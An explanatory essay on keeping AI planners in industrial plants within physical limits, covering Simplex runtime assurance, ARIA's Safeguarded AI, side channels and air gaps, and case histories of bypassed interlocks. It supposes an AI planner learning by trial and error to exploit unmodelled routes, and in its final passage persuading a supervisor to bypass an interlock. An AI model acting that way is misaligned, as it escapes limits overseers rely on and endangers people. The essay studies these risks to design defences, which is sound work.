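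Sha illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. A verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any. The wrapper then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the list fails the check or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

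Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular rudder angle is the right one. In Sha's solution, the module allows a command if the simple controller could still cope with the state it would lead to. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a second one based on control laws for the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can stabilise.

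Deciding when to switch requires distinguishing states that are acceptable now from states that can remain acceptable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent the crash.

The calculation is simple for a warehouse cart that travels at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs

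4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres

to stop. Suppose the decision module checks the cart ten times a second, and the planner could accelerate it at 1 metre per second squared between checks. By the next check the cart could have covered 0.405 metres and reached 4.1 metres per second, from which it would need another 4.2 metres to stop. The module must therefore hand over to the brakes while the cart is at least 4.61 metres from the wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common version of this method, which shrinks the set of recoverable states by the most that could change in one time step.

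The tank fits the same pattern. Its simple controller turns the pump off, its decision module is the float, and the system can recover from any level at least a centimetre below the rim.

Engineers use the broader term runtime assurance for systems that watch a controller and override it when necessary. The controller can be a person, as in a May 2016 case that Hobbs and colleagues describe. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

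Like the float switch, runtime assurance provides a safety guarantee that holds for any main controller, so engineers can update or replace that controller without repeating the safety proof. But Hobbs and colleagues say that the guarantee becomes invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model, and that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller rather than replace it.

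On a wet floor, the cart's brakes might decelerate it at only 1 metre per second squared. The decision module would still switch at 4.61 metres, as designed, but the cart could hit the wall at about 2.6 metres per second. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out more generally in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a plant behaves, so a Simplex design made for the healthy plant may not work for the faulty one. A steel buffer in front of the wall would stop the cart on a wet or dry floor, provided it was strong enough for the cart's top speed.

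Some later designs relax the requirement for a verified backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks made while the system runs. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. This approach allows better backups, but safety depends more on the checks and the model they use.

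Stopping can be the backup when sensors are unreliable. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes a laboratory with nine computer-controlled cars that sometimes collided. A Simplex version of the camera system located the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time and reported a confidence level, so that other parts of the system could stop any car whose position was unclear.

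Researchers have begun to replace the complex controller with AI agents. In *GURU* (2026), a design for engineering and operations work, learned agents perform most tasks, a rules engine acts as the decision module, and validated conventional algorithms form the verified tier. But *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) leaves open whether such methods can be used with language-model agents, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken parts. Defining the recoverable states may be harder still. The cart's recoverable states depend on a speed and a distance, but no comparable formula exists for an agent that sends emails or signs contracts.

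### The backup in ARIA's programme

Dalrymple's original plan for Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme, included a similar pair of controllers. A high-performance policy would run the plant as long as the verifier could show that it was safe. When verification failed, a backup policy would take over, with lower performance but stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. In the self-driving example that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the backup follows a smaller set of safety rules and uses a world model with weaker assumptions.

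Simplex switches when the plant gets too close to a state it can't recover from, whereas ARIA's design would switch when a proof fails. A wrong model can still yield a valid proof, and then nothing would trigger the switch. ARIA therefore also proposed monitoring for signs that the model is wrong.

ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained these policies. Dalrymple told ARIA in a November 2025 interview that general AI models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team. Ammann, who has taken over as director while Dalrymple stays on as technical adviser, says another reason is that an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely.

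The programme moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into open-source tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity its first area of application. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it has £59 million in funding and is accepting applications for cybersecurity work. It is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann's plan still mentions a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup as one possible application, but this is no longer the programme's central goal.

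### Three conditions for a physical limit

The claim that no sequence of commands can exceed a physical limit depends on three conditions, and proving that a plan is safe in the model doesn't establish any of them.

Every effect that matters must pass through the interface. The tank doesn't meet this condition because of the pipe from the spring. If the planner could control a valve on that pipe over a network, it could cause the overflow itself, even with a working float switch.

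The limit must also stay in place. The figure of 9.02 metres holds only if the switch is still wired into the pump's supply and set at 9 metres. If a technician bypasses the switch during a repair and forgets to reconnect it, the planner can fill the tank to the rim, and no one would see a difference before then.

Finally, the actions that the limit permits must be safe, and stopping must be safe too. Below 9 metres, the switch allows every pump rate, including zero for a week, which could leave the town without water. The town could also run out of water if the float stuck in the raised position and kept the pump off.

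## Can effects escape by a route that nobody modelled?

The pipe from the spring was a made-up example, but real systems have also had routes that nobody modelled. In two laboratory experiments, automated searches used physical effects that the designers had not planned for, which suggests what a planner might discover by trial and error. At two nuclear sites, malware reached networks that a firewall or a lack of internet access was supposed to protect, and these cases suggest where an inspector should look first.

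### A cell whose output went nowhere

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex let a search process design a circuit on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections are set by a string of bits loaded from a computer. Thompson used 100 of the cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to produce one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and a different one for a 10 kHz tone. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts in under 5 nanoseconds, and even the faster tone takes 20,000 times longer than that to repeat.

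The search described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the program bred the other 49 from high scorers, with random mutations. After 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests over two to three weeks, the circuit appeared to work perfectly.

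Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, so an engineer working from the wiring diagram would have removed them as useless. Yet holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit, even though no neighbouring cell took its output as an input. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced the others through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

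The circuit also worked over the temperature range of about 10°C in which the search had run, but it began to make mistakes when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the best string onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another 100 generations of the search restored perfect performance.

### A circuit that picked up the radio

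Paul Layzell later tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal on its own, with a target of 25,000 cycles a second. He used ten transistors joined by programmable switches, but no capacitors, which normally set the timing. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports that 10 of the 20 runs succeeded.

Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Layzell had found that oscillation was too unlikely to arise by chance, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise. The search then produced amplifiers, which seem to have picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory. These signals were steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

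Other circuits depended on equipment in the room. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on a path to ground through the oscilloscope that was measuring them, and failed without it.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can reach the simulated circuit. They also report that a simulation of an evolved oscillator did not oscillate, even when it included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real one.

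### What a planner could find by trial and error

A planner that searches only within a world model is in the same position as that simulation. It can exploit errors in the model, but it cannot deliberately use a route the model omits. The verifier cannot account for that route either, so its proof does not rule out a plan accidentally affecting something through it.

A planner that learns from the real plant has no such restriction. Suppose the water company's pump shares a weak electricity supply with a neighbour's pump, and both draw from the same main. Running the company's pump hard lowers the voltage and slows the neighbour's pump, which leaves more water in the main. A planner rewarded for filling the tank quickly could learn to slow the neighbour's pump by trying different pumping patterns and keeping the ones that worked. It would need no model of the neighbour, just as Thompson's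 search used no theory of electromagnetism.

Both experiments repeatedly tested candidates on real hardware and scored them after each test. A company could therefore reduce the risk by training the planner in simulation and freezing its behaviour before installation. If the planner has to learn on real equipment, Thompson's plan for making his circuits more robust would help. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures. A trick that depended on one chip's peculiarities would then score badly, though one that worked on all ten would survive.

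These circuits do not show that an AI program could turn its own computer into a radio just as easily, because the searches could connect components in ways that ordinary digital design forbids. Conventional chips use clocks and fixed voltage levels to keep small disturbances from changing a result, and a program running on one cannot rewire its transistors. The distances were also short. Thompson's cells probably affected only their immediate neighbours, and Layzell's circuit received a signal from across the room but did not control anything there.

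### The contractor's line at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003, Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), entered the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio. Staff had believed that a firewall protected the network, according to HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). The firewall blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used, but a consultant's company had its own line into the corporate network of FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, which connected behind the firewall. The worm came in through that line, spread through the corporate network and crossed into the plant's.

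In an information notice to other operators, the NRC (2003) reported that the flood of traffic disabled a display of the plant's main safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The plant's control and protection functions kept working. In a press release, the NRC (2003) said its rules required safety-related systems to be isolated from other systems or able only to send data to them.

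The agency therefore considered the event minor. Representative Edward Markey disputed this in a letter that the NRC received that October, asking why the plant ran the two systems if they had no bearing on safety. He also pointed out that the reactor had no fuel in it at the time, and that the next worm might strike when a reactor was fuelled. Both sides had a point. The protection system did not need the display to trip the reactor, and the display had an analogue backup. But in an emergency at a running reactor, operators would have had less information for every decision that the protection system left to them.

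The engineers' picture of the network did not include the consultant's line. In February 2002, 11 months before the infection, the NRC had warned operators about connections that bypass network protection. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the warning but did not tell the plant's computer engineers about it. After the infection, the company began requiring a record of every external connection and put a second firewall between the corporate and plant networks.

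An AI planner on the corporate network would have had the same path into the plant as the worm. A data diode that let data flow only from the plant network to the corporate network would have closed that path, even if nobody had known about the consultant's line, because the line ended on the corporate side. The diode would have made no difference if the line had ended inside the plant network. One-way hardware therefore reduces the number of places where an unknown connection matters, but somebody still has to search the protected side for them.

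### How Stuxnet probably reached Natanz

Stuxnet was a worm built to sabotage industrial equipment, most likely the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. The control systems there had no internet connection. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* concludes that a removable drive would have had to carry the worm the last part of the way.

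Each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through, so researchers could trace it back. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014), based on more than 2,000 files, identifies five Iranian organisations as the first victims of the 2009 and 2010 versions. Four worked in industrial automation, and the fifth was probably the main manufacturer of the centrifuges. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) explains that the logs show every infection began outside the plant, although early accounts had suggested that the worm escaped from it.

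*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist who thinks contractors carried the worm in on USB sticks and mobile devices. They had legitimate access to the site, so the attackers did not have to get through its firewalls or data diodes. A network drawing shows cables, so it would not show a person carrying a drive through the gate. The contractors may not have known they were carrying the worm. A scenario from the security company Symantec, summarised in CCDCOE's *Stuxnet (2010)*, allows for either a willing or an unwilling carrier.

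Attackers often use removable drives to get into air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any less secure network. The security company ESET analysed 17 sets of espionage tools designed for such networks and discovered over 15 years. All 17 used USB drives, according to SecurityWeek. More recently, a group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal information from isolated European government systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

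Some supposedly isolated networks are indirectly connected to the internet. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes intruders who spent up to ten years inside networks with no direct internet access. They had entered through other systems that faced the internet.

### Signals across an air gap

Researchers have shown in laboratories that a computer with no network connection can signal weakly to nearby equipment by heat, sound or radio. These are side channels, unintended physical paths by which information or influence enters or leaves a system. The signal normally has no effect unless a receiver can detect it and something interprets it.

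None of ESET's 17 toolsets used a channel of this kind, according to Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage*. This is some evidence that attackers find USB drives easier to use, but it covers only discovered tools, and a faint signal may be harder to notice than a file on a drive. An AI planner's options might also differ from those of a human spy, who can usually arrange for somebody to carry a drive.

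### Learning about the outside

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, argues in *Side-channels* that it is much easier to keep information out of a computation than to keep it in. Somebody outside a computer can measure its radio emissions, listen to it or open the case, but a program inside has no such instruments for observing its surroundings. If the program computes a deterministic function, one whose output depends only on its input, and the hardware computes that function correctly, then the result for a given input is the same wherever the computer is, so the computer's surroundings cannot have influenced it.

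| Position | Ways to influence the other side | Ways to learn about the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the computer | Any physical means | Any physical means |
| Inside a deterministic computation | Its output and its running time | Only its inputs |

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the inputs must not reveal the facts that the designers want to withhold. Games of Go that a program plays against itself would meet this condition, and a simulation of randomly shaped objects obeying Newton's laws might, but text collected from the internet would not. Second, the program must have no access to a clock, a network, random numbers or any other source of unpredictability, and it should use error-correcting memory. Dalrymple says neither condition holds by default. If a laboratory made a decent effort to meet the second, he would "bet the farm" that an AI built for an unrelated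 task could not learn any virology through side channels.

Commenters on the essay objected that real hardware does not compute functions perfectly, because cosmic rays flip bits in memory and heat causes errors. Dalrymple conceded that no machine is free of faults but argued that the leak would be tiny. He cited a US government study that found 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and estimated that training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. Multiplying these figures gives between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults in the whole training run. Any bits that got through would be almost completely random, so they would contain almost no information about life on Earth.

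A second objection concerns timing. Spectre and related processor flaws allow a confined program to read data it should not see. Dalrymple replied that these attacks need a clock or something similar, which his design would remove. His critic was not convinced, because a program might build a timer from some other unpredictable hardware behaviour, which would make all of these attacks possible again. Dalrymple pointed to blockchain programs, which must give identical results on every computer that runs them, as evidence that strict determinism is practical. They show that ordinary programs can be deterministic, but they are weaker evidence about a program that is looking for a way around determinism.

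Another commenter noted that even a deterministic program can learn something about its processor. Computers round off decimal numbers, so the total of a long list can depend on how the machine divides the work among its cores. Details like this might help the program work out what type of computer it is running on. Dalrymple thought most of them were so natural that computers anywhere would share them, but agreed that designers should filter out some of the more arbitrary ones.

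Dalrymple's case seems strong for an AI that solves abstract problems. It is much weaker for a planner that runs a plant, because the planner needs readings from the real world, and these reveal things that nobody meant to include. If the water in the tank rises while the pump is off, the planner can infer another inflow. Its designers could still withhold the site plan and the make of the float switch, which might slow the planner's discovery of a route that nobody modelled but would not prevent it from affecting something by accident.

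### How much can get through

Some critics consider AI confinement hopeless. They argue that no gatekeeper can be proved secure unless the proof covers its hardware, its power supply and even the building's air conditioning, down to quantum mechanics. An AI might, for example, influence the cooling system by varying its computer's heat output, or it might even discover new physics.

They are right that no such proof exists, but a useful limit may not require one. The argument about the tank did not describe every molecule of water. It used a maximum flow rate, and physics sets maximum rates for signals too. For a channel with steady random noise, the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the greatest number of bits per second that can cross it reliably:

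*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *B* is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal that reaches the receiver and *N* is the power of the noise. With 10,000 hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, the limit is 10,000 bits a second. If shielding reduces the signal to a hundredth of the noise, the limit falls to 144 bits a second. In open air, doubling the distance cuts a radio signal's power to a quarter, which lowers the limit further, to 36. Adding noise on purpose also lowers the limit.

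The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, applies this reasoning in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) to AI data centres whose owners might try to evade an international agreement. The paper proposes metal enclosures, filters, deliberate noise, sensors and surprise inspections to keep hidden communication to a few thousand bits a second, since eliminating it would cost far more. At 5,000 bits a second, copying an AI model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The materials would cost an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, roughly, of the price of the computers they would surround.

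This design exists only on paper. It comes from a three-week literature survey, which recommends building a prototype and attacking it. The design also assumes an opponent who would stop rather than risk getting caught, which may not describe an AI planner. The shielding also has to stay in place, with its doors shut and no new cables through the wall.

A data-rate cap that protects a model hundreds of billions of bits long from theft may do little to protect a plant, because a command can be one byte. At 144 bits a second, a planner could send 18 such commands every second. The risk to a valve or a pump depends more on whether anything on the other side would respond to them than on the data rate.

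Simple hardware has an advantage here because it is insensitive to weak signals. Bird and Layzell's circuit could detect faint radio signals only because its input drew almost no current. A contactor whose coil needs 5 watts will not close in response to a stray microwatt, which is 5 million times too weak. A wireless sensor or a networked valve controller is built to respond to weak signals, so it deserves more suspicion than a relay. An inspector looking for unmodelled routes could start by listing everything near the planner that can turn a small signal into a large action. That list would have included the consultant's line at Davis-Besse and the contractors at Natanz.

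## Who or what removes the limits after installation?

A float switch protects a tank only while it stays wired into the pump's supply. Designers may replace such a limit with software in the next model, intruders may reprogram it, and staff may switch it off to finish a job. Staff probably disable limits far more often than the other two groups, but the clearest evidence of how much protection a hardware limit provides comes from a decision by designers.

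### Two radiotherapy machines with the same fault

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. The electron beam it used to produce X-rays was about 100 times stronger than the one it used for electron treatment. The stronger beam hit a target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam for X-ray treatment, or magnets that spread the weaker beam over the treatment area for electron treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

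The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in a later model, the Therac-25, and relied more on software (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). Hospitals in the US and Canada installed 11 Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive radiation overdoses.

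Two of the overdoses, both fatal, happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. Each time, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. Only part of the program registered the correction, so the turntable's position no longer matched the beam settings. The first patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

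The Therac-20 had the same fault because it shared some code with the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using its Therac-20, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions, which triggered the fault. Leveson and Turner explain that the fault was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

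This is close to a natural experiment, because the two machines shared a software fault and only one had independent hardware. But the Therac-25 also accelerated its beam by a new method and to a higher energy, while the Therac-20 was an older design, already proven in hospitals, with a computer added for convenience. The comparison also covers only one fault. A different one caused the last overdose, and nobody has established which faults caused the other three. Some injuries may be missing from the record, since a US government study found that the FDA knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The hardware's effect at Chicago is still hard to dispute, because the tripped fuses showed it working.

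The last overdose, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, came from a counter. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. Another part of the program added one to that variable on every pass through a loop, but the variable could hold only the values 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator happened to press a button at that moment, and the beam came on with a mirror where the target should have been. If a tester had pressed the button 100 times at random moments, the chance of never seeing the fault would have been roughly

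(255/256)^100 ≈ 0.68

AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company modified the switches that sensed the turntable's position and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at Yakima later gave that claim as one reason they had not suspected the machine when an earlier patient developed burns.

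In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic's owner recommended a separate device to check the turntable, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November. AECL announced such a device in February 1987, along with a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse. By then some hospitals had added their own hardware. AECL told the Vancouver clinic that its extra interlock was redundant, but other users disagreed.

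*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a review of what had changed in 30 years, reports that engineers still often replace hardware backups with software. A proof that an AI planner is safe could give them another reason to do so. If the planner has never come close to tripping the float switch in five years, the switch will look unnecessary in the next model. But five years without a close call are little evidence against a fault that appears only in rare conditions.

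### A key left in the wrong position

On the evening of 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of a petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, while the control room's screens showed nothing unusual. E&E News identified the site as Petro Rabigh. Investigators found that intruders had put malware, later named Triton, on at least six of the plant's safety controllers, the industrial computers that shut down the process when a reading becomes dangerous. Triton was built to replace the program on these controllers.

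These controllers have a physical key switch, and one of its positions allows reprogramming. The intruders could alter only the controllers that somebody had left in that position. The switch was therefore a useful limit, but a safety controller works normally with its key in the wrong position, so the plant's daily operation didn't depend on anyone turning it back. By contrast, a mixer with a cut interlock wire stops, so somebody repairs it.

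The plant escaped serious damage partly because the intruders made mistakes. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant went into its fail-safe state. A similar shutdown in June was a warning, but the manufacturer's specialists took the controller to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. The US government has attributed the attack to a Russian research institute and charged one of its employees.

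A safety controller does not run the process, so reprogramming it does not cause an accident by itself. The danger comes when something also makes the process misbehave, as an alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) pointed out. An intruder who controlled both an AI planner and the trip system could reprogram the trip system and make the process misbehave at the same time. So could a planner with access to the software for programming the trip system. Voting among three channels would not help if all three ran the same altered program.

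The remedies are mostly simple. The manufacturer advises keeping the controllers in locked cabinets, removing the key, and showing operators an alarm whenever a controller can be reprogrammed, and the Canadian alert repeats this advice. The FBI also recommends regular audits of the keys, an isolated network for the safety system, and a unidirectional gateway for any application that needs the system's data. An AI planner connected through that gateway could read the safety system's state but could not use the connection to change it.

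*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) recommends layers of protection that malware has less chance of altering, such as relay logic, pressure relief valves and dikes around dangerous liquids. A technician could set a relief valve to the wrong pressure, but an intruder could not do so over a network. A buyer should find out whether a key switch physically disconnects the programming path or only sets a value that the controller's software reads. If it only sets a value, that software is part of the trusted base.

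### Robot limits that depend on software

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues tested a modern robot from a major manufacturer. They found flaws through which an attacker could take complete control of the robot's computers remotely, and they carried out several kinds of attack that they had predicted. Possible effects included less precise movements and interference with safety measures. They warned that manufacturers were gradually moving safety functions from hardwired logic into software, which makes a security flaw more likely to endanger people.

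They also contacted 50 robot users and researchers for a survey, and 20 replied. About 30 per cent of those (six people) found the default safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60 per cent (12 people) had needed to customise them. The sample is small, and customising a limit may be legitimate, but the results suggest that the force and speed limits on a working robot may differ from those the manufacturer tested.

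The obvious repair, a software update, can be slow to arrive because it may stop production or introduce new bugs. Pogliani, Quarta and colleagues (2019), in *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, add that many such machines were built before factories were networked and cannot be replaced quickly. Pogliani, in *Breaking… the laws of robotics*, calls on designers and factories to plan for these attacks from the start. A speed limit set by a robot's gearbox does not depend on software updates.

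### How often staff switch off a guard

The best-known figures on bypassed guards come from a German study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), published by HVBG, a forerunner of the insurers' body DGUV. The study collected questionnaires from about 1,000 workplace safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. The experts estimated that staff had bypassed around a third of all protective devices, either permanently or for certain tasks. That figure is an average of expert opinion, not a count, and DGUV describes the study as exploratory. The study also found that machine operators greatly underestimated the extra danger.

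A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, gathered answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that 27.2 per cent of machines had a defeated safeguard, 17.2 per cent temporarily and 10 per cent permanently. The two surveys don't show whether the problem has shrunk, because the first asked about devices and the second about machines, but most respondents to the second thought it had shrunk. These respondents volunteered through trade fairs, journals and social media, so they may not be typical.

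Half of the respondents knew of an accident or near miss caused by a defeated safeguard. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary of the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated safeguards.

Bypassing on this scale would overwhelm the reliability figures that engineers calculate for interlocks. Let *p* be the chance that an interlock is broken when somebody needs it, and let *b* be the chance that somebody has bypassed it. The chance that it fails to act is then

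*b* + (1 − *b*)*p*

The table applies this to the single and duplicated interlock channels described earlier, each tested yearly. It assumes that an emergency is equally likely at any time and that a bypass disables both channels of the duplicated pair.

| Use of the bypass | Single channel fails to act | Duplicated channel fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 time in 230 | 1 time in 4,100 |
| One day a year | 1 time in 140 | 1 time in 340 |
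| Permanently, on one machine in ten | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 10 |

One day of bypassing a year makes the duplicated channel about 12 times more likely to fail, enough to lower its calculated rating from SIL 3 to SIL 2. If one machine in ten has a permanent bypass, the second channel makes almost no difference. The real effect may be worse, because people often bypass a guard to work close to the moving parts.

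### Why people do it

Respondents to the newer DGUV survey most often linked bypassing to clearing faults (63 per cent), setting up a machine (52 per cent) and repairing it (51 per cent). In each of these jobs, a worker may need to watch the machine move with the guard open. If the manufacturer provided no safe way to do that, the worker can leave the job undone or bypass the guard.

Workers also bypass guards to save time. Suppose a packaging machine jams 20 times a shift. Clearing a jam takes two minutes if the worker opens the guard properly and restarts the machine, or 20 seconds with the guard bypassed. Bypassing it saves more than half an hour a shift, and the worker may do this for years without an injury.

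About half of the respondents recalled a case in which a superior knew of a bypass. In companies that tolerated bypassing, safeguards were defeated on 33 per cent of machines, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere, and these companies were twice as likely to have had an accident resulting from a bypass. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, since companies with badly designed machines may be more inclined to tolerate bypassing. More than a fifth of respondents had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard, usually while installing or testing a machine.

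People can mistake a working interlock for a faulty one and bypass it. At a plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, workers cleaned reactors by washing them out and draining the water through a valve at the bottom. A pressure interlock kept that valve shut on a reactor in use, but workers could bypass it. *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), a report by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, concludes that on 23 April 2004 a worker probably went to the wrong reactor and bypassed the interlock. If the worker believed this reactor was the one being cleaned, the locked valve would have looked like a fault. The reactor was full, hot and under pressure, and its flammable contents escaped and exploded, killing five people and seriously injuring three.

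The factory's owners had received several warnings. In 1992, a hazard analysis recommended changing the bypass to make misuse less likely, but the owner at the time, Borden Chemical, did not change it. A second analysis in 1999 recognised how severe the consequences could be, but rated the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient protection. Formosa Plastics bought the factory in 2002. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, a worker at another Formosa plant opened the valve on the wrong reactor in 2003, but the company decided that Illiopolis needed no changes because its valve controls were different. In February 2004, a worker at Illiopolis bypassed one of these interlocks and released a significant amount of vinyl chloride. The company decided to add controls, but had not added them when the explosion happened two months later.

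Haste played a larger part at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in West Virginia in 2008. The CSB found that staff, under pressure to resume production, restarted the plant before they had finished checking the equipment and calibrating a new control system. They deliberately overrode an interlock meant to keep chemical residue out of a vessel until the vessel was ready. ISHN, a safety magazine, reports this override as a principal cause of the accident. During a restart, the plant has not yet reached the conditions its interlocks require, so they block steps that staff are waiting to take.

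### Making the bypass harder, or pointless

One response is to make guards harder to defeat. A coded switch responds only to a matching part on its own door, so other objects cannot trigger it. EN 1088, the European standard for guard interlocks before ISO 14119, required designers to prevent simple tampering, according to AutomatykaOnline's *Manipulacja*, a Polish trade article. But coded switches do nothing about the lost half hour. They also fail if the supplier provides a spare matching part, and some respondents to the German survey said that machines had arrived with such spares.

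A plant can also allow bypasses but control them. Staff might need a key held by somebody outside the production team, and each use could start a timer, light a lamp and create a record. Leveson has reviewed newer systems in which operators could turn off an alarm without leaving any sign for the next shift. Her general rule is that it should be easy to reach a safe state and hard to reach a dangerous one.

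Removing the reason for bypassing may be more effective. If the packaging machine jammed twice a shift instead of 20 times, a bypass would save about three minutes. Respondents to the DGUV survey said staff defeated light barriers and similar devices much less often than movable guards, and DGUV thinks this is because the devices get in the way less. Manufacturers in Germany must now avoid creating incentives to defeat a guard.

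For setting up and repair, a manufacturer can provide a maintenance mode. Take the food mixer from earlier, where *D* is 1 when the door is shut and *C* is 1 when the controller commands the mixer to run. Let *B* be 1 while a maintenance key is turned, and let *H* be 1 while a technician holds down a button. Leaving out the start button, the motor runs when

(*D* AND *C* AND NOT *B*) OR (*B* AND *H*)

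is 1. With the key turned, a second circuit also limits the motor to a crawl. The technician can now watch the blades with the door open, and they stop when the technician lets go of the button. The controller has no control over the motor in this mode, because *C* appears only alongside NOT *B*.

This arrangement also makes a forgotten key obvious within minutes, because normal production cannot restart while the key is turned. At the Saudi plant, a key in the wrong position had no visible effect on production. The same approach is harder to apply to a large chemical process, which may be impossible to run slowly by hand. The safest maintenance mode there may be a complete shutdown.

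### When the planner asks for a bypass

An AI planner cannot bypass a hardwired interlock itself, but it may be able to ask someone who can. Suppose a planner that runs a chemical vessel tells the shift supervisor that a temperature sensor has drifted, that the last three trips were false, and that a bypass until Monday would save the batch. The planner may well be right, but if the supervisor agrees, the vessel loses the interlock's protection even though nothing is wrong with the wiring.

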